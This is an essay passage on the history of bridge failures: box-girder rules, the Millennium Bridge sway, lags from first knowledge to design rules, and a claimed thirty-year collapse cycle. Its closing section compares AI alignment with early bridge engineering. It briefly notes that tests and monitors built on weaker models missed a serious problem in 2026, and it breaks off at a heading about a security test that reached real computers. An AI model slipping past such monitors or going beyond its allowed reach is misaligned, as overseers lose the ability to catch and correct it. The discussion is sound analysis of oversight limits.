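Under the new rules, engineers had to allow for bows in the plates and stresses left by welding. The government applied these rules to existing bridges too. Hansard (1971) records a parliamentary question about 42 bridges that the government had partly closed and 61 whose construction it had delayed. Of the 51 highway bridges then in service in England, 32 needed strengthening, as did 28 of the 37 that had not yet opened. According to Charrett, most needed no more than 12.5 per cent extra steel, and some needed hardly any.

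The rules were deliberately cautious and gave no credit for some of the strength that plates have after buckling, so these numbers do not mean that 60 bridges were about to fall. Scheer, who took part in the international response, later called it an overreaction. Critics also attacked the rules in *The Guardian*, and Imperial College, where much of the research took place, published a rebuttal (Hansard, 1972). An MP asked what would be left of the box girder's economic advantages (Hansard, 1972).

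Meanwhile, university laboratories crushed diaphragms and complete girders. One test girder, designed to the interim rules, was 140 feet long. Engineers from many countries discussed the results in London in February 1973, the month of Merrison's final report. Massonnet and his colleague René Maquoi told them that the ideal theory was completely inadequate for stiffened plates in compression. *Box Girder Bridges*, a review from the period, was more pessimistic, arguing that nobody could control the shape of very large, thin plates during construction and that designers should generally use several smaller, stiffer boxes. Most of the profession preferred to limit how far plates could bow and allow for the bowing in the calculations.

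Merrison's committee also wanted independent engineers to check both the permanent design and the method of construction, and a clear division of responsibility between designer and contractor. Merrison did not expect codes or contracts to eliminate "the results of stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", but thought they could discourage them. A simpler version of the technical rules went into Part 3 of the British bridge code BS 5400, published in 1982. Working from a draft of Part 3, the Federal Highway Administration estimated that the British rules for stiffened flanges were 10 to 15 per cent more cautious than those it was proposing for America.

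### Why the response was quick

The rules that followed the Dee and Tay collapses also took only about two years, but they mostly compensated for engineers' ignorance with a larger safety margin. The Merrison rules gave designers a way to calculate the strength of an imperfect plate, which is closer to the kind of method bridge engineers waited 31 years for after the Tacoma collapse.

The main reason is probably that most of the theory already existed. The committee concluded that engineers knew enough mechanics to design large box girders but lacked adequate guidance in using it, so its job was to collect, test and simplify existing knowledge. University laboratories could break large girders, and computers could calculate how a plate behaved after it buckled, which is very laborious by hand.

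The government also had a strong motive to act, because it had dozens of similar bridges in use or on order. It could restrict traffic on trunk roads until engineers had checked the bridges, a power the Board of Trade had lacked over old railway bridges. The failures also came so close together that it was hard to dismiss them as one firm's bad luck.

Even this response came too late for some bridges. West Gate fell four months after Milford Haven, while its designers were strengthening it. Koblenz fell five months after the interim rules appeared in Britain, and Germany did not replace its own rules on plate buckling until 1978. In 1973 another box girder collapsed at Zeulenroda, in East Germany, and killed four people. The authorities kept the collapse secret because it happened on the anniversary of the building of the Berlin Wall, and engineers in the West learned of it only after the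 Wall came down.

### The four dates

The explanation lag is zero for ideal flat plates and about three years for real ones, counting from 1970 to the final report. Tests in the early 1970s support the longer figure, because they showed that the theory designers actually used could badly overestimate the strength of a stiffened flange. However, the committee thought the mechanics was already adequate, so one could argue for zero for real plates too. The second adoption lag would lengthen to 35 years if it were counted to the British code of 1982 instead of the 1973 rules.

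| | Buckling of an ideal flat plate | Failure of a bowed, welded plate |
|---|---|---|
| First published knowledge | 1849 (Fairbairn) | 1947 (Winter) |
| Collapse | 1969–1971 | 1969–1971 |
| Accepted predictive explanation | 1891 (Bryan) | 1973 (Merrison) |
| Routine design rule | By 1952 (German stability code) | 1973 (Merrison rules) |
| Explanation lag | 0 years | About 3 years |
| Adoption lag | About 100 years | 26 years |

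## The London Millennium Bridge, 2000: sideways swaying caused by walkers

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later. It swayed from side to side so much that people held on to the balustrades, but it did not fall. Dampers, devices that absorb the energy of motion, cured the swaying, and the bridge reopened in February 2002. Two decades after the opening, researchers still disagreed about how the walkers had set the bridge moving.

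### The sideways push of walking

A walker's left foot lands slightly to the left of the body's centre and pushes the ground to the left, and the right foot pushes it to the right. Two steps make one sideways cycle, so a person who takes two steps a second pushes from side to side once a second, or at 1 hertz (Hz). The push is at most about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag. When people in a crowd step at random times, most of these pushes cancel. The total grows with the square root of the number of people, so two thousand people push about as hard as 45 people walking in step.

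Designers therefore ignored the sideways force, but the London bridge was unusually easy to move sideways. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, written by two of the bridge's engineers, describes a very flat suspension bridge whose cables rise only 2.3 metres over a centre span of 144 metres. Left to swing freely, the centre span sways at 0.49 Hz, the south span at 0.77 Hz and the north span at about 1 Hz, which is the rate of ordinary walking.

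Two separate teams at the engineering firm Arup had analysed the design, and another firm, Mott MacDonald, had done its own analysis. Arup's *Introducing the Millennium Bridge* reports that the design met every code, but that the codes did not cover this kind of movement. When the engineers repeated the checks after the closure, they found no error that could explain the swaying. As at Tacoma, independent checks did not reveal the problem because every checker left out the same effect.

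### Opening day and earlier cases

Up to 2,000 people were on the bridge at once on the first day. The centre span swayed by about 70 millimetres and the south span by about 50. The swaying started when the crowd was large and died away when people left or stood still. It stopped growing once many walkers could no longer walk properly.

Other bridges had swayed sideways under crowds before the Millennium Bridge did. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) lists about 30 bridges that have swayed this way. A report from 1972 describes a German footbridge that swayed strongly under 300 to 400 people. Film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge in New Zealand, swaying at about 0.7 Hz under a protest march. In 1993 Yozo Fujino and colleagues published a study of the Toda Park Bridge, a Japanese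 footbridge that moved by more than a centimetre under crowds of up to 2,000. Video of the crowd suggested that at most a fifth of the walkers were in step with the deck.

The closest warning came in 1999 from the Passerelle Solférino, an arched footbridge in Paris. According to American Scientist, its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal weaknesses such as swaying. It still swayed by 2 centimetres on its opening day and closed that evening. Petroski had expected a bridge failure around 2000, and he counts the problems with these footbridges as that failure.

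The London designers did not know about most of these cases, which had received little publicity. The published accounts would not have helped them much anyway, since none included measurements of the force the walkers exerted.

### The crowd tests and the critical number

Arup began crowd tests on the closed bridge in July 2000, with 100 people. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published the findings the following year. On a moving deck, each walker pushes on average in the direction the deck is already going, with a force proportional to its speed:

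*F* = *kV*

Here *V* is the sideways speed of the deck. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, recommend setting *k* to 300 newton-seconds per metre. At that value, each walker pushes a deck moving at 0.1 metres a second with an average force of 30 newtons.

The bridge's own damping also produces a force proportional to speed, but in the opposite direction. For a span that sways at a frequency *f*, this force is 4π*cfMV*. *M* is the mass that takes part in the motion, and *c* is the damping ratio, the bridge's damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent it from swinging at all. Walkers near the ends of a span have little effect because the deck hardly moves there, so on average each walker counts as half. The two forces balance when *NkV*/2 = 4π*cfMV*, which gives the critical number of walkers:

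*N* = 8π*cfM*/*k*

Any sway dies away with fewer walkers than this and grows with more. *V* has cancelled out, so this number doesn't depend on the size of the sway. A successful test with too small a crowd therefore shows very little about how the bridge will behave with a larger one, which may be why the dancers in Paris did not reveal the problem.

For the north span, *M* was 113,000 kilograms, *f* was 1.03 Hz and *c* was 0.0075. The formula gives

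*N* = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300

or about 73 people. In December 2000 the engineers tested that span by sending people back and forth across it in growing numbers. Newland, in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, reports that the deck moved only slightly more as the crowd grew, until 166 people were walking. The swaying then increased so violently that the engineers stopped the test. The span can hold perhaps 700.

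The formula therefore erred on the safe side, predicting less than half the number of walkers needed to start the swaying. This may be partly because sway needs something to start it and takes time to build up. Low and Burnton noticed that the deck sometimes stayed still for a while after the crowd had passed the critical number. But with 100 walkers, the formula predicts that the sway would double about every 40 seconds, so a delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The recommended *k* is also a single round figure for all frequencies, and a value of about 130 would fit this test.

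### Did the walkers fall into step?

Arup had an explanation within three weeks. *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (Bridge Design & Engineering, 2000) reports that Tony Fitzpatrick of Arup blamed people walking in step. By his account, some walkers' steps match by chance and move the deck slightly. Others then find it more comfortable to step in time with the deck, which makes it move more.

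Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, using methods developed for fireflies that flash in unison. The deck is a mass on a spring, and every walker pushes it from side to side:

*M* d²*X*/d*t*² + *B* d*X*/d*t* + *KX* = *G* × (sum of sin *θ*ᵢ)

*X* is the deck's displacement, *B* its damping, *K* its stiffness and *G* the greatest push of one walker. The angle *θ*ᵢ shows how far walker *i* has got through the left-right cycle. It changes at the rate

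d*θ*ᵢ/d*t* = *Ω*ᵢ + *sA* sin(*ψ* − *θ*ᵢ + *α*)

where *Ω*ᵢ is the walker's natural pace, *A* the size of the sway, *ψ* the deck's own place in its cycle and *α* a fixed lag. The number *s* measures how sensitive people are to the motion. If the deck is still, everyone keeps their own pace. If it sways, walkers speed up or slow down towards its rhythm, and those whose natural pace is close enough lock on to it. This happens above a critical crowd size of

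*N* = 4*cK*/(π*GsP*)

where *P* measures how many people naturally walk at the deck's rhythm. In *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, the wobble and the synchrony "emerge together" at this point, and neither comes first.

With *s* at 16, the formula gives about 150 walkers, close to the 166 in the test. But Strogatz and colleagues had no measurements of *s* and chose its value to fit that test, so the agreement is weak evidence for the formula. They called their equation for the walkers "much more tentative" than the one for the bridge. The test also made synchrony more likely, because the engineers had asked people to walk at the pace that matched the north span.

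Four days after the opening, Brian Josephson, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, wrote that the problem had "little to do with crowds walking in step", and compared it to people trying to keep their balance in a small boat. John Macdonald, an engineer at the University of Bristol, later worked out how people who walk at random and keep their balance in the normal way can cause a large sway, as described in the university's *Why did the London Millennium Bridge 'wobble'?*

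If two people put a foot down at the same moment, one the left foot and the other the right, their sideways pushes are equal and opposite. If the deck then moves left, it carries both feet with it while the bodies lag behind. The left leg leans further out and pushes harder to the left. The right leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the right. Although neither person has changed the timing of their steps, the pushes no longer cancel, and the net push is to the left, the direction the deck is moving.

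This effect is large enough to matter, according to a rough calculation. If a leg acts as a rigid strut 1.17 metres long under a 77-kilogram person, each metre of extra lean adds about 645 newtons of sideways push. At two steps a second, a foot has been down for a quarter of a second on average, so the deck has carried it a distance of *V*/4. The extra push is then about 160*V*, roughly half of Arup's 300*V* and close to the value implied by the north-span test. The estimate leaves out how the body moves and where the next foot lands, and both can change the result a good deal.

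Belykh and colleagues describe the walkers' effect as negative damping, which the wind supplied at Tacoma. If each walker changes the damping by an average amount *σ*, which is usually negative, the total is

*c*ₜ = *c*₀ + *Nσ*

where *c*₀ is the bridge's own damping force per unit of speed. The bridge becomes unstable when *N* reaches −*c*₀/*σ*. They simulated three kinds of walker, one that could not synchronise, one that could do so weakly and one that did so readily. In all three cases the sway began to grow when the total damping fell below zero. Any synchrony came afterwards. Their simulated bridge had a damping ratio of about 0.02, well above the 0.0075 that Strogatz and colleagues used, so the simulations say more about the order of events than about the size of the crowd.

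Observations of real bridges are stronger evidence against synchrony as the trigger. London's centre span swayed at 0.49 Hz, and people would have had to slow down to one step a second to match that. In 2003 Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swayed at two frequencies at once under a festival crowd, and neither matched the average walking pace. Films of the London opening show people's heads and shoulders rocking together, but Belykh and colleagues know of no film that shows feet landing in step.

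One of their co-authors, Allan McRobie, had changed his mind. He had earlier attributed the swaying to synchronised walking in *Millennial wobbles* (2000) and co-authored the 2005 model.

The newer theory depends on how walkers judge their balance. In its simulations, those who judge it against the moving deck reduce the sway, while those who judge it against their still surroundings increase it. Laboratory tests offer some evidence that people do the latter, but few such tests exist. In 2025 *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributed the swaying to the older explanation, that walkers matched their steps to the bridge's rhythm. This may well have made the swaying worse once it had started, but the evidence now favours walkers' efforts to keep their balance as the trigger.

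### Repair before explanation

Arup considered stiffening the bridge until every span swayed faster than 1.3 Hz, which it took as the upper limit for walkers. The centre span's frequency would have had to nearly triple. Frequency grows with the square root of stiffness, so the span would have needed to be about nine times as stiff, or more than ten times allowing for the weight of the extra steel. Stiffening it that much would have spoiled the bridge's slender appearance.

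The engineers added damping instead. They installed 37 viscous dampers, mostly under the deck. Each is a cylinder in which a piston pushes through fluid. They also added more than 50 tuned mass dampers, mainly as a precaution against vertical bouncing. These are heavy weights on springs that move against the bridge's motion.

The engineers designed for two people per square metre, compared with a peak of about 1.5 on opening day. People in packed crowds push sideways on the deck less because they have no room to walk freely. Damping ratios rose from 1 per cent or less to between 15 and 20 per cent, and the centre span, which sways more slowly, needed even more. On the north span, an increase from 0.75 to 15 per cent raises the calculated critical number of walkers from 73 to about 1,460, twice as many as the span can hold. On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across the bridge three times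 at different speeds, and the deck's accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits.

The repair worked because Arup's formula depends on how hard people push, whatever their reason. The engineers could measure this force on the bridge itself and then add damping with a wide margin. Either theory of the walkers' behaviour would have led to the same repair. Newland wrote afterwards that engineers had "a good understanding" of the problem, and he was right about how much damping the bridge needed.

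The explanation matters more for bridges that nobody has tested. A designer who attributes swaying to synchronized walking might leave the dampers out of a bridge that sways at 0.4 Hz, because nobody walks that slowly. Belykh and colleagues argue that this would be dangerous, since walkers can feed energy into a deck over a wide range of frequencies. Arup's tests support this claim down to 0.48 Hz, the lowest frequency tested, where people could keep up their normal pace and follow a snaking path as the deck moved. The tests went no higher than 1.03 Hz, so designers of bridges outside that range have to rely on theory.

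### The four dates

In 2001, Britain's Highways Agency included sideways swaying in its loading standard for bridges. The standard gave an upper limit of 1.5 Hz, but Low and Burnton knew of no basis for that limit.

The explanation lag is one year, because by then a designer could have used Arup's formula to predict the danger. The lag would be at least 25 years if we also required a settled account of how walkers make the deck sway.

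| | Sideways swaying caused by walkers |
|---|---|
| First published knowledge | 1972 (German footbridge) |
| Failure | 2000 (closure, no collapse) |
| Accepted predictive explanation | 2001 (Dallard and colleagues) |
| Routine design rule | 2001 (British loading standard) |
| Explanation lag | 1 year |
| Adoption lag | 29 years |

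## What the seven cases show, and whether collapses recur every thirty years

In most of the seven cases, someone had written about the failure mode long before it destroyed a famous bridge. The median time from the first publication to a routine design rule was 30 years. The median time from the collapse to an accepted explanation was only one year, but that figure is much less reliable.

The table lists the one failure mode that best fits what happened in each case. The lags are in years, and the brackets show their range under other defensible dates.

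| Case | First published knowledge | Collapse | Accepted explanation | Design rule | Explanation lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee: weak in bending | 1830 | 1847 | Before the collapse | 1849 | 0 (0–52) | 19 (19–25) |
| Tay: steady wind | 1759 | 1879 | Before the collapse | 1881 | 0 (0–82) | 122 (15–122) |
| Quebec: weak latticing | 1891 | 1907 | 1908 | By the 1920s | 1 (1–40) | About 30 (30–72) |
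| Tacoma Narrows: flutter | By 1841 | 1940 | 1971 | 1950s | 31 (10–31) | About 110 |
| Silver Bridge: corrosion cracking | 1926 | 1967 | None yet for the timing | 1978 | 59 so far (0–59) | 52 (40–135) |
| Box girders: bowed, welded plates | 1947 | 1969–1971 | 1973 | 1973 | 3 (0–3) | 26 (26–100) |
| Millennium Bridge: sideways sway | 1972 | 2000 (closure) | 2001 | 2001 | 1 (1–25) | 29 |

The explanation lag depends heavily on which failure mode one picks. It is 0 years for the Dee if the girder was too weak, and 52 if it buckled. For the Tay it rises to 82 if we require a theory of gusts. For the Silver Bridge it drops to 0 if a theory of fracture is enough, without any way to predict how fast corrosion enlarges a crack. The median is 0 years if we use the shortest defensible figure for every case, and 40 if we use the longest.

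The adoption lag is more certain, at least at the lower end. The same exercise gives medians of 29 and 100 years, and no case is shorter than 15 years. The starting date for Tacoma is fairly secure because Provis is not the only early source. The bibliography of *Errors in Structural Engineering* also lists an 1841 paper by J. S. Russell on the vibration of suspension bridges and an 1844 account of how a gale wrecked part of Brighton's chain pier.

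Most of the adoption lag came before the collapse. The median time was 28 years from first knowledge to collapse and 3 years from collapse to rule. It seems to have taken a disaster to turn the knowledge into a rule. However, these cases are famous because bridges collapsed. They leave out any failure modes that engineers read about and promptly designed against, so the typical lag is probably shorter than 30 years.

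Damage short of a disaster may change the rules more slowly. Scheer recalls brittle fractures in two bridges in and near Berlin, built in the 1930s of a new structural steel. In 1960, German engineers issued preliminary recommendations on choosing steel for welded structures, followed by a directive in 1973. If 1960 were taken as the date of adoption, the Silver Bridge's adoption lag for fracture would fall to 40 years.

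### Missing theory, unused theory and unheeded warnings

Even careful designers could not have calculated the wind speed at which the Tacoma deck would start to flutter, because the theory was missing. Theory was also missing for the corrosion in the Silver Bridge, and partly missing for Milford Haven. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures* argues that predicting the Milford Haven collapse required a computer model that accounted for the steel yielding and the plates changing shape as the load grew. Such models were difficult to run in 1970, and the design code did not cover the problem.

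Engineers seem to find a missing theory sooner when they can easily reproduce the failure. The Millennium Bridge was still standing, so they could measure the unknown force by sending people across it, and they had a usable formula within a year. Studying flutter required wind tunnels and a new way of testing deck sections. Corrosion cracks grow over decades in places nobody can see.

In other cases the theory existed and the designers did not use it. The Dee girders were too weak by Hodgkinson's rule, and the Tay piers were too weak for Rankine's wind pressure. The designers had reasons, some better than others. Stephenson relied on wrought-iron bars to strengthen the girders, while William Pole ignored Rankine's figure because it came without a reference. Quebec is a borderline case, because Engesser's method for latticing was in print but nothing yet showed that it was better than Szlapka's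 rule.

In every case except the Silver Bridge, there were also warnings that nobody acted on in time. Painters measured the sag of the Dee girders, Henry Noble heard the Tay's ties rattling, and Norman McLure reported the bent chords at Quebec. These warnings were physical signs in the bridges themselves, and somebody could have stopped the trains or cleared the site without any theory.

Warnings from other bridges were easier to dismiss. American Scientist gives an example relevant to the Millennium Bridge. The Golden Gate Bridge swung sideways in 1987 under a crowd celebrating its fiftieth anniversary, but footbridge designers regarded such cases as anomalies. Hindsight exaggerates how clear these warnings were. Nobody knows how many sagging girders and rattling ties Victorian inspectors ignored without harm.

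In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that some form of human error was the main reason for them. Human error includes both the unused theories and the unheeded warnings, which need different remedies. A better textbook can teach a designer an unfamiliar formula, but it doesn't help a bricklayer who hears a rattle and has no one to report it to.

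Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, suggests that engineers paid least attention to past failures when technology was advancing fastest, as it was in bridge building from the 1840s to the 1930s. He adds that the profession took them more seriously after Tacoma. West Gate is a counterexample, since it fell four months after another bridge by the same designers had collapsed.

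### Sibly and Walker's explanation

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, argued that the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses had a common history. In Brady's summary, some effect hardly mattered in the early examples of a type of bridge, so designers could safely leave it out of their calculations. The method worked, and others used it for larger bridges. Over the years they forgot why it had been safe to ignore the effect, and eventually somebody "simply extended the design method once too often".

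The Dee girder shows how this can happen. As such a girder gets longer, the weight needed to buckle it falls faster than the weight needed to tear it. Suppose that at 30 feet, buckling the girder takes three times as much weight as tearing it. At 60 feet it takes one and a half times as much, and at 90 feet the two weights are equal. Every girder shorter than 90 feet would then break as Hodgkinson's rule predicts, and each successful test would make the rule look safer, but a 98-foot girder would buckle first.

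Quebec fits this account well, because builders had sized latticing by practical rules for 25 years without a comparable failure. Tacoma fits if slenderness counts as well as size, since its span was only the third longest in the world. The Tay fits badly. American Scientist points out that none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to, and that wind pressures high enough to show the design was unsafe had already been published.

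Sibly and Walker did not include the Silver Bridge, but a version of their argument applies to it. A cracked bar can simply be repaired when each link of the chain has 20 bars, but it can bring down the bridge when each link has only two. The designers had made the chain cheaper rather than bigger, which removed a margin that protected against something they were not thinking about.

Scheer accepts that a small change in size or slenderness has sometimes made a minor effect decisive. Petroski goes further, arguing that success leads to failure and failure to success. Scheer finds this "too far fetched" because the causes of collapse are so often banal. Yet he repeats a story that fits Petroski's argument. After one of Brunel's bridges collapsed, he congratulated his employer, because he had been planning to build a dozen more of the same type.

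The detailed evidence for Sibly and Walker's theory comes from four collapses. Brady also writes that they examined 143 accidents, which suggests a survey, but that number seems to come from D. W. Smith. Scheer credits Smith with a list, published in 1976, of 143 bridge failures between 1847 and 1975, and describes Sibly and Walker's work as a history of four bridges. Petroski writes in American Scientist that Sibly's thesis dealt with four types of bridge and mentioned Milford Haven only in its concluding remarks. Sibly and Walker may still have consulted Smith's list.

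### The thirty-year cycle

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses came about thirty years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered the pattern as "a point for discussion" and acknowledged that it might be a coincidence.

If these had been the only bridge collapses, coincidence would be a poor explanation. If three dates were chosen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of all four gaps being between 28 and 33 years would be about 1 in 4,000.

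But there were many other collapses to choose from. BridgeForum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists at least one failure in 24 of the 52 years from 1847 to 1898, and it is far from complete. Scheer cites an 1895 survey in the *Railway Gazette* that counted 502 railway bridge collapses since 1878. Suppose someone starts at any year and looks for a collapse within three years of each of the next four thirty-year marks. If collapses occur in 24 years out of 52, they will find one near all four marks about 95 per cent of the time. The same would be true for a cycle of 25 or 40 years.

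That calculation is a little unfair to Sibly, who was interested only in collapses where designers had stretched an accepted method too far. If only one bridge a decade qualified, the same search would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, and the pattern would be mildly surprising. It is hard to say how many qualified, because nobody drew up the list in advance.

The thirty-year pattern looks like a product of selection, because it survives replacing two of its five collapses but not adding the ones it omits. Two omissions are obvious. An iron railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, fell under a train in December 1876, possibly because of fatigue in a cast-iron part, and 92 people died. The Silver Bridge fell in 1967 through a process that engineers had not expected in its steel. If these two replace the Tay and the box girders, the gaps between collapses are 29, 31, 33 and 27 years, which still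 fits a thirty-year cycle. If all seven are included, two of the gaps are only three years. Adding the Swiss railway bridge at Münchenstein, which fell in 1891 and killed more than 70 people, splits another gap in two.

The proposed cause is also doubtful. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for "a communication gap" to open between one generation of engineers and the next. Such a gap could explain why designers of suspension bridges forgot about the wind, but not why a collapse in one type of bridge should come thirty years after a collapse in another.

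The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, a summary of Petroski's argument, links each collapse to the next. After a disaster, engineers switch to a different type of bridge, build it cautiously at first, and then push the design further until it fails. In this account, they moved from trussed girders to trusses, then to cantilevers, suspension bridges and box girders.

Parts of this are true. The Forth Bridge was a cantilever partly because of the Tay collapse, and engineers preferred suspension bridges for long spans after Quebec. But they were already building suspension bridges long before the Dee collapse, and box girders spread because postwar Germany was short of steel. The replacement bridges at the Tay and Tacoma were the same types as the ones that fell.

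A new type of bridge is not always an improvement. NASA (2013) describes British engineers who responded to the early suspension-bridge failures with radically new designs, which were often ruinously expensive and nearly obsolete by the time they were finished. Roebling instead improved the suspension bridge.

Petroski found a parallel in the work of the literary scholar Franco Moretti, who argues that genres of novel also rise and fall over about thirty years. Petroski admits that neither pattern's regularity has a good explanation.

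### Petroski's forecasts

If collapses recur every thirty years, the pattern should help predict the next one. In 1993 Petroski forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, one whose deck hangs directly from its towers on slanting cables, would fail in or around 2000. He had sensible reasons. In a 2006 article for AISC, the American steel construction institute, he explains that engineers had intended these bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but that spans were approaching 3,000 feet by the 1990s. The cables were also vibrating in ways nobody had expected, often when wind and rain came together. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, they swung by as much as four feet, according to American Scientist.

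No cable-stayed bridge collapsed in the way Petroski expected. Engineers controlled the vibrations by fitting dampers and tying cables together. In 2004 he proposed that the failure due in 2000 had happened after all, in the swaying footbridges of Paris and London. Those bridges fit Sibly and Walker's mechanism, because their designers had left out a force that had never mattered before. But they fit the forecast much less well, since one was an arch and the other a suspension bridge, neither fell, and nobody died.

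After the I-35W highway bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007, a reporter asked Petroski whether this was the predicted disaster. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* quotes his answer that 2007 "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded the collapse because its cause was not a new type of behaviour.

The same pattern puts the next failure in about 2030, and Petroski thought a cable-stayed bridge was the most likely to fail. In 2004 he also worried about concrete box girders, which builders were using for longer spans. If any type of bridge counts, a closure counts as a failure, and the date can be off by seven years, the forecast is almost certain to come true. A fair test would count the forecast as correct only if a cable-stayed bridge collapsed between about 2027 and 2033 because of some behaviour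 that its design code did not cover.

Two cable-stayed bridges did fall in 2018, the Chirajara Viaduct in Colombia and the Morandi Bridge in Genoa. The viaduct had a badly designed beam in one of its towers, and the Morandi Bridge had gone without necessary repairs. Neither collapse involved the vibrations that had worried Petroski.

### What usually brings bridges down

Water destroys far more bridges than unknown physics does. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* summarises data on more than 500 American failures. Floods and scour (the erosion of soil around foundations by moving water) caused almost 53 per cent of them, and collisions and overloading another 20 per cent. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail*, apparently drawing on the same survey, attributes only about 3 per cent to errors in design and construction combined.

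The 1993 Midwestern flood inflated the share of failures caused by water in those years, but *Review of Hydraulic Bridge Failures* also puts the share at about half, using a different database, and water caused about half of the 143 failures on Smith's list. Smith attributed only one of the 143 to an inaccurate structural analysis.

These counts depend on who keeps the records. The American survey lists 64 failures in New York, apparently in part because the state's transport department ran one of the main databases. Scheer's book is skewed in another way. Of its 536 failures, 199 happened during construction or involved temporary scaffolding, and only 54 came from floods, ice or storms. On the blog The Happy Pontist, a bridge engineer argues that the book includes too few floods, which are probably the biggest cause of collapse in history. Scheer says his cases are not a representative sample,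 and engineers do write more about puzzling failures than about bridges that a river washed away.

None of these surveys has a category for failures caused by physics that nobody understood. The seven cases involve ten bridges, which would make up about 2 per cent of a list as long as Scheer's, and the theory was available for several of them. Such failures are rare, but they matter more than their number suggests because a failure mode that designers did not account for can affect every bridge of the same design, as it did with the box girders, while scour usually threatens one bridge at a time.

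Scheer finds hardly any failures that more detailed calculation would have prevented, and says Smith reached the same conclusion. He also doubts that modern safety theory, which treats loads and strengths probabilistically, will reduce the number of collapses, because gross mistakes do not follow a probability distribution.

Scheer's view of calculation is closer to Sibly and Walker's than it looks. A more detailed calculation only refines the answer for the failure modes already in it. Moisseiff could have calculated the static stresses at Tacoma more precisely, and the bridge would still have collapsed. Scheer's claim is therefore compatible with missing theory as a cause of collapse, if the theory concerns something the designer had not thought of. The diaphragm at Milford Haven remains an exception.

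### Recent collapses

The best-known collapses of the past two decades mostly involved familiar dangers. In Minneapolis, the gusset plates, which join the members of a truss, were too small. In Genoa, 43 people died when the Morandi Bridge fell, and in July 2026 a court sentenced the motorway operator's chief executive at the time of the collapse to 12 years in prison.

The footbridge that fell at Florida International University in March 2018, killing six people, is harder for Scheer to explain. *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, attributes the collapse to calculation errors, inadequate checks and ignored warning signs. A correct calculation would have shown that a critical joint had too little reinforcing steel.

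In 2024 a container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and a typhoon flood destroyed the Phong Châu Bridge in Vietnam. The Carola Bridge in Dresden also fell that year. Of the three, it comes closest to a case of missing theory, because nobody can yet calculate when stress corrosion will break a particular bridge.

The Hongqi Bridge in Sichuan, China, opened in September 2025 and partly collapsed on 11 November, after a nearby reservoir was filled. Caixin's *水库蓄水后马尔康红旗特大桥垮塌 调查指地质勘察弄虚作假* (2026) reports an official finding that the survey and design firm had not assessed whether the slope under the bridge was stable. Investigators also found that geological survey work had been falsified, and seven people face criminal investigation.

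In October 2026, part of a road bridge in Atlanta gave way. Engineers suspect old age and soil washing out from around the bridge, rather than a vehicle strike (Llerena and Winters, 2026, *Assessment underway as Moores Mill Road bridge remains closed*).

The cause of one recent collapse is still undetermined. In August 2026, a new span in Old Town, Maine, fell while workers were placing its concrete deck, according to Coast 93.1's *MDOT to Lead Inspection of Old Town Bridge Collapse* (2026). Rupertus (2026) reported in *What we know about the bridge that collapsed in Old Town* that the public still knew little about the cause four days later. The collapse may involve something new, though collapses during construction seldom do.

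## Whether AI alignment resembles early bridge engineering

Several writers have compared AI today with bridge building before engineers had a theory of structures. Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did so in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He wrote that people built bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some fell in ways nobody had foreseen. He thought people were now doing the same with large systems that make decisions from data. In one of his examples, an ultrasound of his unborn child showed white spots, which a geneticist took as a sign of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics behind this came from a study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the spots were noise the older machine could not have shown.

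Jordan focused mostly on fields like medicine and commerce. Since then, companies have built general-purpose models that can work alone for more than a day, so the comparison now applies much more broadly.

Shaw's slides, which date from 2016 or later, cite a 1985 estimate that an idea in software takes 15 to 20 years to get from basic research to widespread use. But she had in mind programs that people write. A modern AI model gets its behaviour from training, and nobody designs the steps it follows, so her path from craft to science may not apply to it.

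Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the field has gone backwards. Posting as So8res (2023), he argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI researchers once tried to understand how minds work, and that most have given this up because training ever larger networks gets results faster. He expects three problems to follow:

1. Any understanding of AI systems will probably make them more capable before it makes them safe.
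2. Without a mature science, regulators cannot tell a real solution from a fake one.
3. Some part of the theory will have to work the first time anyone relies on it with high stakes.

Engineers at Quebec met a version of the second problem, because nothing showed them which formula for the lattice bars was right.

In 2023 Soares wrote that researchers mostly lacked a precise understanding of what happens inside AI models. They now have tools that turn a model's internal activity into sentences, but those sentences sometimes contain fabricated claims. Soares's complaint still largely holds, because nobody has a theory that predicts a model's behavior from its training.

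AI alignment most resembles early bridge engineering in how its methods fail. Bridge designers kept extending a method that had worked, until a factor they had left out became decisive. AI developers also check each new model largely with tests and monitors they developed on weaker ones, and in 2026 those checks missed a serious problem.

### A security test that reached real computers

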